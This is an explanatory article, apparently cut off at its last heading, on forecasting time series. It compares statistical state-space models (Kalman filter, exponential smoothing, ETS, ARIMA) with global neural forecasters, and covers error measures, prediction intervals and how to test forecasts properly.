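# Statistical State-Space Models and Neural Networks for Forecasting Time Series

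## Time series, forecasts and how they are scored

Time series forecasting predicts a quantity from its past values. Suppose a retail chain has monthly sales figures for 5,000 products, some sold for fifteen years and others for eight months, and must order stock for the next quarter. It could fit a small equation to each product, with a level and perhaps a trend and a December peak, and estimate the equation's few parameters from that product's sales alone. Or it could train one large neural network on all 5,000 histories to forecast any product's next three months from its recent sales. A model fitted only to a product with eight months of sales cannot estimate its December peak, because the data cover less than a full year. The network can learn December patterns from thousands of other products, but it may wrongly apply a pattern from toys to umbrellas.

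Statistical state-space models are small, explicit models in which unobserved quantities such as level and trend evolve over time and generate the observed values. They include exponential smoothing, which updates those quantities by a fraction of each new forecast error, and ARIMA, which predicts a series from its own past values and past errors. Neural forecasters are flexible functions, often with millions of adjustable numbers. Since 2023, many have come pretrained, which means that a developer trains the network once on a large collection of series and users apply it to new ones without fitting anything.

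Real retail data are harder to forecast than the invented chain suggests. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes a contest on the daily sales of 3,049 Walmart products in 10 stores. The data contain 30,490 series for individual products in individual stores, and 42,840 series including the totals for stores, states and product groups. Many series include long runs of zeros, because on many days a store sells none of a given product.

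### The basic terms

A time series is a sequence of observations of one quantity, usually at regular intervals, written $y_1, \dots, y_T$. The forecast origin is the time of the last observation available to the forecaster, and the horizon, $h$, is the number of steps to predict beyond it. The chain that orders for a quarter using monthly data has a horizon of 3 months, and teams in the M5 competition had a horizon of 28 days.

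A trend is a long-term rise or fall. It may change the series by a fixed number of units or a fixed percentage each period. Percentage trends need caution because, as the textbook chapter *Time series components* points out, "10% every year" means unbounded exponential growth if nothing stops it. A seasonal pattern repeats with a fixed and known period, $m$. For example, $m$ is 12 for monthly data with a yearly cycle and 7 for daily data with a weekly cycle. Daily shop sales usually have both a weekly and a yearly cycle. The remainder, or noise, is the variation that trend and seasonality don't explain.

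Covariates are additional inputs that may help to predict the series. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) introduce *fev-bench*, a collection of 100 forecasting tasks, and distinguish static covariates, such as a shop's location, from covariates known only for the past and those known ahead, such as a public holiday or a planned price. A test can easily include covariates that would not be available when the forecast is made. For example, historical data may contain the temperature for the month being forecast, but someone ordering stock in advance would not have it.

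A point forecast is a single number for each future period. A quantile forecast at level $q$ is the value that the outcome should not exceed with probability $q$. Two quantiles bound a prediction interval, so the interval between the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles should contain 80% of outcomes. A quantile is often more useful to a retailer than a point forecast. A retailer that accepts running out in one month in ten should stock enough to meet demand at the 0.9 quantile, which is well above the middle of the range.

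*Criteria for Classifying Forecasting Methods* (Januschowski, Gasthaus and colleagues, 2022) describes several sources of uncertainty about a forecast. In a sales forecast, sales vary at random, the estimated parameters may be off, the form of the model may be wrong, the covariates may be inaccurate, and the relation between covariates and sales may change. An interval that allows only for the random variation will tend to be too narrow.

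### Statistical or neural, local or global

A local model is fitted to a single series, so forecasting 5,000 products requires 5,000 sets of parameters. A global model has one set, estimated from all the series together.

Whether a model is local or global is separate from whether it is statistical or neural, although exponential smoothing is nearly always local and recent networks are nearly always global. A linear regression that predicts next month's sales from the last twelve months is a statistical model, but it is global if it uses one set of coefficients estimated from all 5,000 products. A network trained on the sales of one product is local. Researchers mostly trained networks this way at first, with mixed results, according to Januschowski and colleagues, and got better results with global training. Much of the difference is due to model size, because one series has enough data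 to estimate only a few parameters, and a network with millions of parameters needs a large set of related series.

Januschowski and colleagues call the division between "statistical" and "machine learning" methods probably "tribal". They observe that, in practice, "statistical" has meant variants of exponential smoothing and ARIMA, while "machine learning" has meant either neural networks and random forests or everything else. The division also doesn't match the one between linear and non-linear methods, since exponential smoothing with a damped trend is non-linear and some machine-learning methods are linear. Their criticism matters for reading the evidence because a global network that beats local exponential smoothing differs from it both in pooling data and in using a more flexible function. Finding out which difference produced the gain requires a further competitor, such as a global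 linear regression.

A global model can use its shared parameters to forecast each series separately, without modeling how the series are related. For example, it can forecast umbrella sales without accounting for whether umbrellas and raincoats sell on the same days.

The choice also affects when the computing happens. Local software typically re-estimates its parameters for every forecast, whereas a retailer can train a global model once a month and use it daily. On a large set of weekly retail series, Januschowski and colleagues timed a standard exponential smoothing program at about 30 milliseconds per series, including the time to choose a model. A recurrent neural network, which processes a series one step at a time, needed about an hour of training and then about 100 milliseconds per series on an ordinary laptop.

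### Testing on later data

A close fit to the data used to set a model's parameters is weak evidence that the model forecasts well, because a flexible enough function can reproduce any history. Forecasters therefore hold back the end of each series, fit the model on the earlier part and compare its forecasts with the held-back values. The M5 organisers did this in two stages. Teams first received 1,913 days of sales and could check their forecasts of the next 28 days on a public leaderboard. The organisers then released those 28 days and ranked the teams on the following 28, with no feedback until the competition ended.

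A single split of this kind is a fixed-origin test. Svetunkov (2025) explains in *Rolling Origin* that an outlier or a sudden shift in level can make a poor model look better than a good one in such a test. A rolling-origin test repeats the split at several dates. With 60 months of sales and a horizon of 3, a forecaster might fit on the first 48 months and predict months 49 to 51, then move the origin to month 51 and predict months 52 to 54, and so on for four tests. The fitting data can grow with each move (an expanding window) or keep a constant length by dropping the oldest months (a rolling window). Collections with few series need more origins, so fev-bench uses up to 20 for datasets of fewer than 10 series and one for datasets of more than 2,000.

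Information about the future can still leak into the data during preparation. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast evaluation for data scientists*, measured the effect on a simulated random walk, a series in which each value is the previous one plus a random shock. No method can be expected to beat the naive forecast on such a series, where the naive forecast repeats the last value. They split the series into slow and fast components and forecast each with its own model. When they redid the split at every origin, using only past data, the root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared error) was 5.65, against 3.46 for the naive forecast. When they split the whole series once, before the test, the error fell to 3.12. The apparent skill came from the slow components, which contained information about later values.

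The naive forecast is worth including in any test, as is the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same point in the last cycle. Hewamalage and colleagues added the naive forecast to a published test of Autoformer, a neural forecaster, on daily exchange rates 720 days ahead. Repeating the last rate gave a mean squared error of 0.817, compared with 1.447 for Autoformer in the original paper, which had not included the naive forecast.

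### Scaled errors

The simplest summary of a test is the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the forecast errors regardless of sign. It works for one series but not for a range of products. An average error of 15 units is excellent for a product that sells 2,000 a month but very poor for one that sells 30, and errors on the big sellers dominate an average over all products.

Dividing each forecast error by the actual sales gives a percentage, but this percentage is undefined when sales are zero, and it favours forecasts that are too low. *Error measures*, a chapter of the same textbook, illustrates the bias with a die. The average roll is 3.5, but a constant forecast of 3.5 has an expected percentage error of 71%, compared with 52% for a forecast of 2.

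Hyndman and Koehler proposed a different divisor in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (2006): the average error that a naive rule made on the past data of the same series. The result is the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE:

$$\text{MASE}=\frac{\frac{1}{h}\sum_{t=T+1}^{T+h}|y_t-\hat y_t|}{\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}|y_t-y_{t-m}|}$$

Here $\hat y_t$ is the forecast of $y_t$. With $m=1$ the naive rule repeats the previous value, and with $m=12$ on monthly data it repeats the value from a year earlier. fev-bench uses the second version. Suppose the naive rule missed by 4 units on average in the past, and a model's three forecasts miss by 3, 5 and 4. The model's average miss is 4, so the MASE is 4/4 = 1.

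The naive rule would not necessarily have done equally well over those three months, because the denominator measures its errors on past data. With $m=1$, those errors come from forecasts a single step ahead, while the numerator may cover many steps. Good methods can therefore score above 1. *Error measures* cites a 2011 comparison by Athanasopoulos and colleagues with MASE values of 1.38 on monthly data and 2.28 on yearly data. MASE is safest for ranking methods on the same series.

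The squared counterpart is the root mean squared scaled error, RMSSE, which Hewamalage and colleagues credit to the M5 organisers:

$$\text{RMSSE}=\sqrt{\frac{\frac{1}{h}\sum_{t=T+1}^{T+h}(y_t-\hat y_t)^2}{\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}(y_t-y_{t-1})^2}}$$

If every past naive error was 4, the misses of 3, 5 and 4 give an RMSSE of 1.02, close to the MASE of 1. Misses of 0, 0 and 12 leave the MASE at 1 but raise the RMSSE to 1.73, because squaring gives the one large miss far more weight.

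Both measures become unreliable when the denominator is close to zero, as it is for a product that sold nothing for nearly all of its history. The eight-month-old products cannot have a yearly MASE because they have no two months a year apart.

### Scoring quantiles and intervals

A quantile forecast needs a score that treats the two sides differently. Quantile loss, also known as pinball loss, does this with the level $q$:

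$$\text{loss}_q=\begin{cases}2q\,|y-\hat y| & \text{if the outcome } y \text{ is above the forecast } \hat y\\ 2(1-q)\,|y-\hat y| & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the 0.9 quantile forecast for a product is 100 units and sales come to 110, the loss is 2 × 0.9 × 10 = 18; if sales come to 90, it is 2 × 0.1 × 10 = 2. The penalty is nine times as large for a forecast that is too low as for one that is too high by the same amount, so the best forecast is the value that only one outcome in ten exceeds. At $q=0.5$ both errors are weighted equally and the loss is the absolute error. Some authors leave out the factor of 2. Shchur and colleagues sum the loss over nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9 and divide by the same past naive error as in MASE, so that products with different sales volumes count equally.

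Coverage is a more direct check on intervals. It compares the share of outcomes that fall inside them with the stated share, and judging it takes many forecasts. If 90 of 100 outcomes fall inside 95% intervals, a chi-squared test gives 5.26 against a critical value of 3.84, enough to reject the stated level at the usual 5% threshold. A forecaster could also achieve 80% coverage with useless intervals, by issuing enormous ones four times out of five and a tiny one the fifth time. Quantile loss penalizes such intervals because it grows with the distance between each quantile and the outcome.

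### Mean, median and series of zeros

The best forecast depends on whether it is scored by absolute or squared error. Raising a forecast slightly increases its absolute error for every outcome below it and reduces it by the same amount for every outcome above it, so the average absolute error is lowest at the median, where half the outcomes lie on each side. Squared error gives more weight to distant outcomes, and its average is lowest at the mean. The mean and median are equal for symmetric data but can differ for asymmetric data, such as sales of slow-moving products.

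If a product sells nothing in seven months out of ten and 1, 2 and 3 units in the other three, its median monthly sales are 0 and the mean is 0.6.

| Constant forecast | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 1.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 1.04 |

When sales are zero in most periods, always forecasting zero gives the lowest absolute error but not the lowest squared error, and a shop that followed this forecast would never restock. *Error measures* makes this point with simulated sales that average 0.05, 0.3 and 0.6 units per period, all with a median of zero. It concludes that MASE is useless for such data because MASE is only a rescaled absolute error. The M5 data also contained many zeros, and the organisers chose a measure that favours forecasts of the mean.

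Forecasters disagree about how much it matters to match a forecast to the error measure used to score it. Kolassa has argued that each measure requires its own forecast, and that a model scored on absolute error should also be trained to minimise it. Hewamalage and colleagues accept this reasoning but cite Koutsandreas and colleagues, who found that on large samples the same methods scored best on most measures, and that training on one measure and scoring on another barely affected accuracy. This makes a mismatch less worrying for ordinary series, but not for mostly-zero sales, where the table above holds however large the sample. Hewamalage and colleagues still object to papers that train the proposed network on absolute error and its rivals on squared error, then score them all on absolute error.

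A forecast with a better score may be no more useful to a shop. *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition* (Kolassa, 2021) describes a product that sells 3 units in a week. A forecast of 4 is better than one of 6, but if the shelf is empty and the supplier ships only in packs of 8, both lead to an order of one pack. Of 929 products at a European retailer Kolassa worked with, only 168 could be ordered singly, and the most common pack size was 12.

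## How a statistical state-space model makes a forecast

A shop that normally sells about 100 umbrellas a month sells 108 this month. Some of the rise may last, perhaps because a competitor has closed, and some may be chance. A state-space model splits each unexpected change into a lasting part and a temporary part, in proportions estimated from the history of the series. The simplest version has two equations, and most larger models add terms to them.

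### The local level model

The local level model assumes that sales scatter around an underlying level that nobody observes directly, and that the level itself drifts. Koopman (2016), in *Local Level Model*, writes it as

$$y_t=\mu_t+\varepsilon_t,\qquad \varepsilon_t\sim N(0,\sigma_\varepsilon^2)$$

$$\mu_{t+1}=\mu_t+\eta_t,\qquad \eta_t\sim N(0,\sigma_\eta^2)$$

The observation equation sets sales $y_t$ equal to the level $\mu_t$ plus noise $\varepsilon_t$. The state equation sets next month's level equal to this month's level plus a random step $\eta_t$. The noise and the steps are independent and normally distributed.

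The forecast depends on the ratio of the state variance to the noise variance, $q=\sigma_\eta^2/\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. If $q$ is zero, the level never moves and the best forecast is the average of all past sales. If there is no noise, every change lasts and the best forecast is last month's sales, known as the naive forecast. Most series fall between these two cases.

### The Kalman filter

The Kalman filter estimates the level one observation at a time. For each month, it keeps $a_t$, the estimate of that month's level from earlier data, and $p_t$, the variance of that estimate.

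Before the month's sales arrive, the forecast is $a_t$. Its error variance is $p_t+\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, because the forecast can miss through a wrong level or through noise. Once sales arrive, the filter computes the forecast error, $v_t=y_t-a_t$, and moves the level by a fraction $k_t$ of it:

$$k_t=\frac{p_t}{p_t+\sigma_\varepsilon^2},\qquad a_{t+1}=a_t+k_tv_t,\qquad p_{t+1}=k_t\sigma_\varepsilon^2+\sigma_\eta^2$$

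The fraction $k_t$ is the gain, the share of the forecast's error variance that comes from uncertainty about the level. The correction is larger when the level is more uncertain relative to the noise in sales. In the last formula, $k_t\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the uncertainty that remains after the correction, and $\sigma_\eta^2$ is the uncertainty that the next random step adds.

Suppose the noise variance for umbrella sales is 8, the state variance is 4 (so $q=0.5$), and the estimated level is 100 with a variance of 8. The forecast is 100, with an error standard deviation of $\sqrt{8+8}=4$, and the gain is 8/16 = 0.5. If sales turn out to be 108, the error is 8, and the model adds half of it to the level, giving 104. The correction reduces the level's variance to 0.5 × 8 = 4. Adding the state variance of 4 for the next month brings it back to 8, so the gain is 0.5 again.

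The gain reaches this constant quickly. Koopman starts the filter with a variance of ten million times the noise variance, which amounts to knowing nothing about the level. With $q=0.5$ the first five gains are then 1.000, 0.600, 0.524, 0.506 and 0.501. None of them depends on the sales figures, because $y_t$ does not appear in the formulas for $k_t$ and $p_{t+1}$. Setting $p_{t+1}=p_t$ and solving for the gain gives its final value:

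$$\alpha=\frac{\sqrt{q^2+4q}-q}{2}$$

For $q=0.5$ this is (1.5 − 0.5)/2 = 0.5. A ratio of 0.1 gives 0.27, and a ratio of 10 gives 0.92.

### Simple exponential smoothing

With the gain fixed at $\alpha$, and $\ell_t$ as the level after the month's correction, the filter reduces to a single line:

$$\ell_t=\ell_{t-1}+\alpha(y_t-\ell_{t-1})=\alpha y_t+(1-\alpha)\ell_{t-1}$$

This is simple exponential smoothing. With $\alpha=0.5$, the latest month has a weight of 0.5 in the forecast, the month before 0.25, the one before that 0.125, and so on. The method predates this justification. According to *Statistical Foundations of Exponential Smoothing* (Snyder, 1988), Brown, Holt and Winters presented exponential smoothing between 1957 and 1960 as a set of heuristics, and businesses liked it because it needed little computing.

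Snyder proposed a state-space model that matches the heuristic more directly, with one random term in place of two:

$$y_t=\ell_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t,\qquad \ell_t=\ell_{t-1}+\alpha\varepsilon_t$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is the whole one-step forecast error, with variance $\sigma^2$, and the level changes by $\alpha$ times this error. Statisticians call this an innovations or "single source of error" model. The corresponding gain in the local level model always lies between 0 and 1, but the single-source model gives stable forecasts for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 2. A value above 1 moves the level by more than the error, which seems unreasonable for noisy sales. Snyder defends it for economic series with a strong business cycle, where one rise tends to follow another and a smaller $\alpha$ would make the forecasts lag.

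### Missing values

If the shop loses its records for a month, the filter skips that month's correction, and the missing figure doesn't have to be estimated first. The level stays at 104, and its variance grows from 8 to 12 as the variance of one more random step is added. The next recorded month has a gain of 12/20 = 0.6, because the estimate from older records is now less certain, and the gain falls back towards 0.5 over the following months.

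Exponential smoothing with a fixed $\alpha$ handles gaps more crudely. *Equations for the Smoothing Models*, in the documentation for the statistical software SAS, sets the forecast error to zero when a value is missing. The level carries over in the same way, but the first observation after the gap gets no extra weight.

Both treatments assume that the reason for the gap has nothing to do with sales. If the months are missing because the shop ran out of umbrellas, demand was probably high in those months, and the estimated level will be too low.

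### Deriving a prediction interval

Forecasting several months ahead is the same as filtering through a run of missing months. The level forecast stays at 104 for every horizon while its variance grows. The single-source equations give the amount. Substituting the level equation into itself, starting from the last level $\ell_T$, gives

$$y_{T+h}=\ell_T+\alpha(\varepsilon_{T+1}+\dots+\varepsilon_{T+h-1})+\varepsilon_{T+h}$$

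The last error enters in full, and each of the $h-1$ earlier errors enters only through its effect on the level. Variances of independent errors add, so the forecast variance is

$$\sigma_h^2=\sigma^2\left[1+(h-1)\alpha^2\right]$$

An 80% interval under a normal distribution extends 1.28 standard deviations to each side. With $\sigma=4$, the interval one month ahead is 104 ± 5.1. Four months ahead, the variance is 16 × (1 + 3 × 0.25) = 28, the standard deviation is 5.3 and the interval is 104 ± 6.8. The Kalman filter gets the same variance by adding 4 to the level's variance of 8 at each of three steps, which gives 20, and then adding the noise variance of 8.

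The upper end of the one-month interval, 109.1, is the 0.9 quantile, so a shop that stocks to that quantile needs about 110 umbrellas. An order for a whole quarter depends on the uncertainty in the three-month total. If the level is higher than estimated, sales in all three months will tend to exceed their forecasts, so the monthly errors cancel less than independent errors would. Treating them as independent gives an 80% interval of ±9.9 for the total, whereas the equations above give ±13.8.

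### Trend, season and the ETS family

Holt's linear method adds a second state, the growth per period $b_t$. The forecast for month $t$ is now the last level plus the last growth, $f_t=\ell_{t-1}+b_{t-1}$, and the forecast error corrects both states. The model in the textbook chapter *Innovations state space models for exponential smoothing* then comes down to

$$y_t=f_t+\varepsilon_t,\qquad \ell_t=f_t+\alpha\varepsilon_t,\qquad b_t=b_{t-1}+\beta\varepsilon_t$$

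If the level is 100, growth is 2 a month, $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$, the forecast for the next month is 102. If sales are then 108, the error is 6. The level becomes $102 + 0.5 \times 6 = 105$ and the growth becomes $2 + 0.1 \times 6 = 2.6$, so the forecasts for the following two months are 107.6 and 110.2.

Letting the growth rate change makes distant forecasts much less certain, because an error in growth accumulates every month. *Forecasting with ETS models*, another chapter of the textbook, gives the variance as

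$$\sigma_h^2=\sigma^2\left[1+(h-1)\left\{\alpha^2+\alpha\beta h+\tfrac{1}{6}\beta^2h(2h-1)\right\}\right]$$

With $\sigma=4$ again, the 80% interval twelve months ahead is ±20.1, compared with ±9.9 for the model without a trend.

A straight-line forecast also becomes implausible far enough ahead. The damped trend multiplies the growth by a constant $\phi$ between 0 and 1 at each step, so the forecast flattens out. From a level of 105 and growth of 2.6, the undamped forecast for twelve months ahead is 136. With $\phi=0.8$ it is 115, and it never rises above 115.4 at any horizon.

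A seasonal model stores one more state for each season, such as one for each calendar month. An additive December effect might be 30 extra umbrellas, while a multiplicative one might be 30% more than the current level. The multiplicative form suits a December peak that grows with overall sales. In *Automatic Time Series Forecasting*, Hyndman and Khandakar (2008) fitted a multiplicative pattern to monthly visitors to Australia and estimated starting factors of 1.38 for December and 0.82 for September. The model uses a fraction of each later forecast error to update these factors, so the pattern can change over the years.

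The error can also be additive or multiplicative. A multiplicative error is a percentage of the forecast, so a product that sells ten times as much has a prediction interval ten times as wide. With the same parameters, additive and multiplicative errors give the same point forecasts but different intervals.

The family name ETS stands for error, trend and seasonal, and three letters identify each model by the type of each component, in that order. ETS(A,N,N) has additive errors, no trend and no seasonality, which makes it simple exponential smoothing. ETS(M,A$_d$,M) has multiplicative errors, an additive damped trend and multiplicative seasonality. Hyndman and Khandakar count five kinds of trend, three of seasonality and two of error, which combine into 30 models. Their software leaves out multiplicative trends unless the user asks for them.

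There are far fewer models to choose from for slow-moving products, because models with multiplicative errors are numerically unstable when the data contain zeros. Only the six fully additive models remain, and even these fit such sales badly, since a normal distribution around a level of 0.6 units a month gives a high probability to negative sales.

The software fits a model by maximum likelihood, searching for the smoothing parameters and starting states that make the observed series most probable. With additive errors, this amounts to minimising the sum of squared one-step forecast errors. Older programs set the starting level, growth and seasonal effects by a rule of thumb. Hyndman and Khandakar estimate them together with the parameters and report that the forecasts are often substantially better. This adds quantities to estimate, which matters for short seasonal series.

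### ARIMA and its overlap with exponential smoothing

ARIMA does without a named level or trend. Its autoregressive part predicts the series from its last $p$ values. The "integrated" part replaces the series by its changes from one period to the next, $d$ times over, to remove a drifting level or trend. The moving-average part adds multiples of the last $q$ forecast errors (this $q$ is a count, unrelated to the variance ratio above). An ARIMA(1,1,1) model, for example, is

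$$y_t-y_{t-1}=c+\phi(y_{t-1}-y_{t-2})+\varepsilon_t+\theta\varepsilon_{t-1}$$

Seasonal versions add terms at lags of whole seasons, with their own orders $(P,D,Q)_m$.

Simple exponential smoothing is the special case ARIMA(0,1,1). In the single-source equations, this month's sales are $\ell_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$ and last month's were $\ell_{t-2}+\varepsilon_{t-1}$. The level rose by $\alpha\varepsilon_{t-1}$ in between. Subtracting one from the other gives

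$$y_t-y_{t-1}=\varepsilon_t+(\alpha-1)\varepsilon_{t-1}$$

so $\theta=\alpha-1$. With $\alpha=0.5$, the ARIMA forecast after the month of 108 umbrellas is 108 − 0.5 × 8 = 104, as before.

Any ARIMA model also has a state-space form. For a series that depends on its last two values, $y_t=\phi_1y_{t-1}+\phi_2y_{t-2}+\varepsilon_t$, the state is simply the pair of most recent values:

$$\begin{bmatrix}y_t\\y_{t-1}\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}\phi_1&\phi_2\\1&0\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}y_{t-1}\\y_{t-2}\end{bmatrix}+\begin{bmatrix}1\\0\end{bmatrix}\varepsilon_t$$

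For moving-average terms, the state must also include past errors. Snyder proves that every linear single-source model converts to ARIMA form and cites Pearlman's 1980 proof of the converse. The same filter can therefore fit ARIMA models, compute their intervals and handle their missing values.

*ARIMA vs ETS*, also from the textbook, lists the equivalents of the additive ETS models:

| ETS model | Usual name | Equivalent ARIMA model |
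|---|---|---|
| (A,N,N) | Simple exponential smoothing | (0,1,1) |
| (A,A,N) | Holt's linear method | (0,2,2) |
| (A,A$_d$,N) | Damped trend | (1,1,2) |
| (A,A,A) | Additive Holt-Winters | $(0,1,m+1)(0,1,0)_m$ |

According to the chapter, neither ETS nor ARIMA is the more general class, although ARIMA is commonly believed to be. ETS models with multiplicative components have no ARIMA equivalent, and many ARIMA models have no ETS equivalent. For example, some ARIMA models return to a fixed mean, but every ETS model has a level that can drift without returning to one. Suppose sales are 108 this month. An autoregressive model with a mean of 100 and a coefficient of 0.5 forecasts 104 for next month, then 102, then 101. Exponential smoothing with $\alpha=0.5$ and a previous level of 100 forecasts 104 for every future month.

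Hyndman and Khandakar fitted ARIMA and ETS models to monthly yields on US government bonds, and the results illustrate Snyder's point about large values of $\alpha$. The ARIMA procedure selected a (0,1,1) model with $\theta=0.322$, which corresponds to $\alpha=1.322$. The ETS procedure selected a damped-trend model with $\alpha=0.9999$, just below the traditional upper limit of 1.

### Structural models and regression terms

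A structural model gives each component its own equation and its own random disturbance. Koopman writes it as $y_t=\mu_t+\gamma_t+\psi_t+\varepsilon_t$, where the terms are, in order, a trend, a seasonal pattern, a cycle and noise. The local level model is the case without a seasonal pattern or a cycle. Because each component has a separate variance, the data can show, for example, that the level drifts while the seasonal pattern stays fixed.

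The model includes a covariate by adding a term $\beta x_t$. If $x_t$ is 1 in months with a promotion and 0 otherwise, $\beta$ is the number of extra umbrellas sold in a month with a promotion. The filter can estimate $\beta$ as another state. The variance of its monthly changes is zero if the effect is constant and positive if the effect may drift. Koopman's example is a series on drivers that spans the introduction of a seat-belt law, where the regression term captures the law's effect on the level.

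ARIMA models take covariates in a similar way. *Forecasting Models for Tidy Time Series* (O'Hara-Wild, Hyndman and Wang, 2026) documents an R package that fits both ETS and ARIMA models automatically. For ARIMA with covariates, the package uses an ordinary regression whose errors follow an ARIMA process. This lets a run of good months affect the forecast, whereas a regression with independent errors would treat those months' errors as unrelated. *Smooth forecasting with the smooth package in R* (2023) combines ETS, ARIMA and explanatory variables in a single-source model.

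A Bayesian structural model has a prior distribution for every unknown, including the variances and regression coefficients, and combines it with the data to give a posterior distribution. Software usually draws thousands of parameter sets from the posterior, simulates a future from each, and computes the forecast quantiles from the simulations. When there are many candidate covariates, the prior can give each coefficient a substantial probability of being exactly zero, so that weak covariates are mostly excluded.

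This changes the intervals as well as the estimates. Suppose the shop has run few promotions, and the posterior for the promotion effect has a mean of 20 umbrellas and a standard deviation of 5. From a level of 104, the forecast for a promotion month is 124. Treating the 20 as exact gives an 80% interval of ±5.1. If the two errors are independent, including the uncertainty about the effect raises the variance from 16 to 16 + 25 = 41 and widens the interval to ±8.2. The prior matters most when there are few data, as in this example.

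### Choosing a model automatically

A retailer with 5,000 products cannot have a statistician choose a model form for each one. *A state space framework for automatic forecasting using exponential smoothing methods* (Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues, working paper 2000, journal version 2002) showed how to automate this choice for exponential smoothing. The state-space form gives every method a likelihood, which can be used to compare methods on the same data.

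The likelihood alone would favour the largest model, so the comparison needs a penalty for each estimated parameter. Akaike's information criterion, AIC, is −2 times the log-likelihood plus twice the number of parameters $k$. The corrected version, AICc, penalises extra parameters more heavily in short series:

$$\text{AICc}=\text{AIC}+\frac{2k(k+1)}{n-k-1}$$

where $n$ is the number of observations. Hyndman and Khandakar fitted an ETS model with five estimated quantities to 55 years of US electricity generation, and the correction added 1.2. With 15 years of data it would have added 6.7. For ETS, their algorithm fits every suitable model and keeps the one with the lowest AIC.

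ARIMA needs an extra stage because differencing changes the data, so the likelihoods of models with different numbers of differences can't be compared. The algorithm therefore chooses the number of differences with a unit-root test, which checks whether shocks to a series have permanent effects. Many such tests favor differencing unless there is strong evidence against it. Hyndman and Khandakar prefer the KPSS test, which favors differencing only when there is strong evidence for it, because too many differences harm forecasts and widen prediction intervals. The algorithm repeats the test on the differenced series until the result is no longer significant. A separate test decides on seasonal differencing.

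The algorithm then searches for the best autoregressive and moving-average orders. Even a modest range of orders gives 480 seasonal models, so instead of fitting them all, it fits four simple ones, takes the best, and tries up to 17 neighbours with slightly different orders. Whenever a neighbour has a lower AIC, the algorithm switches to that model and tries its neighbours, stopping when none has a lower AIC. The search can miss the best model because it only compares each model with its neighbours. The 2008 article uses AIC throughout, but *ARIMA modelling in R*, a later textbook chapter on the same function, gives AICc as the default.

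Neither criterion can be used to choose between an ETS and an ARIMA model, because the two classes compute their likelihoods differently, so the models have to be compared on held-back data. *ARIMA vs ETS* fitted both to 20 years of quarterly cement production. ARIMA fitted those years slightly better, with a root mean squared error of 0.100 against 0.102. ETS forecast the later data better, with an error of 0.184 against 0.200, but a result from one series proves little about the two classes.

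### What the intervals leave out

The interval of 104 ± 5.1 is correct if the errors are independent and normal with constant variance, the model has the right form, its parameters are exact, and the future behaves like the past. Real series rarely meet all these conditions. In the blog post *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014), Hyndman recalls testing ETS intervals on held-back data for the 2002 paper. The 95% intervals contained between 71% and 87% of outcomes.

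The usual formulas for prediction intervals account only for the random errors. Uncertainty about the parameters may have little effect at short horizons and a large effect at long ones. Hyndman illustrates this with a random walk whose constant drift is estimated from 50 observations. An error in the drift repeats at every step, so its effect grows in proportion to the horizon, while the effect of the random errors grows only with the horizon's square root. Accounting for the drift error widens the interval by about 1% one step ahead and by about 35% forty steps ahead. Most other models have no exact formula, so Snyder, Ord and Koehler's *Prediction Intervals for ARIMA Models* proposes approximations that account for estimation error.

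Parameter uncertainty probably does not explain most of the shortfall in Hyndman's test. *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016) reports simulations in which the software was given the correct ARIMA orders and estimated only the parameters. The prediction intervals' coverage was just below the nominal 80% and 95%.

The choice of model can matter far more. For US electricity generation, Hyndman and Khandakar's two algorithms produced these forecasts for 2013 from the same data up to 2003, in billions of kilowatt-hours:

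| Model chosen | Forecast | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ETS(M,A,N) | 4,371 | 3,012 to 5,730 |
| ARIMA(2,1,2) with drift | 4,529 | 4,172 to 4,887 |

The point forecasts differ by less than 4%, but the ETS interval is almost four times as wide. Much of the difference in width comes from the trend, because the growth rate can vary over time in the ETS model, while this ARIMA model holds its long-run growth constant. Each interval is calculated as if its own model were right, so neither accounts for the possibility that the other model is. Combining the forecasts of several good models partly remedies this. *The Innovations State Space Model*, the documentation of another R package, describes an option to do so by keeping a chosen number of the best-ranked models instead of one.

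Non-normal errors are easier to deal with. *Prediction Intervals* (Chatfield, 1998) advises checking the normality assumption wherever an interval relies on it, and mentions resampling as an alternative. In resampling, the software simulates thousands of futures from the fitted model, drawing each error at random from the model's past errors, and takes the interval from the quantiles of the results. If the past errors are skewed, the interval will be too. But these errors come from the data used to fit the model, and Chatfield notes that errors on new data are often larger. Resampling also cannot produce a kind of shock that the series has never had.

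## How a neural network makes a forecast

A neural forecaster is a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers, called weights. It has no equation for a level, a trend or a December peak. The weights start out random. During training, the network forecasts past periods whose outcomes the developer already knows, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the errors.

### Windows and rescaling

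Suppose the retail chain has 60 months of sales for each product and wants a network that takes 24 months as input and forecasts the next 3. A window of 27 months fits into each series at 34 positions: months 1 to 27, months 2 to 28, and so on. Each position gives one training example, with the first 24 months as the input and the last 3 as the values to forecast. The 5,000 products together give 170,000 examples, although overlapping windows repeat much of the same information.

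*DeepAR* (Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus, 2017) starts some training windows before a product's first sale and fills the gap with zeros, so the network also learns to forecast products with little or no history.

Sales figures for products that sell 30 and 2,000 units a month need to be put on a similar scale, because the non-linear functions inside a network work well only over a limited range of values. DeepAR divides each series by one plus its average in the input window, then converts the outputs back. Another common method subtracts the mean of the values in the window and divides by their standard deviation. If umbrella sales have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, sales of 108 become 0.8, and an output of 0.4 converts back to 104.

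Rescaling can leak information about the future if the mean includes the months to be forecast. The pretrained forecaster t0-alpha, described in *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026), avoids this by scaling each input value with the mean and standard deviation of the values up to that point, and scaling the answers with the statistics at the forecast origin. It then applies the arcsinh function, which barely changes small values but turns a value 10 standard deviations above the mean into 3.0, so that one extreme month doesn't dominate.

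### Adjusting the weights

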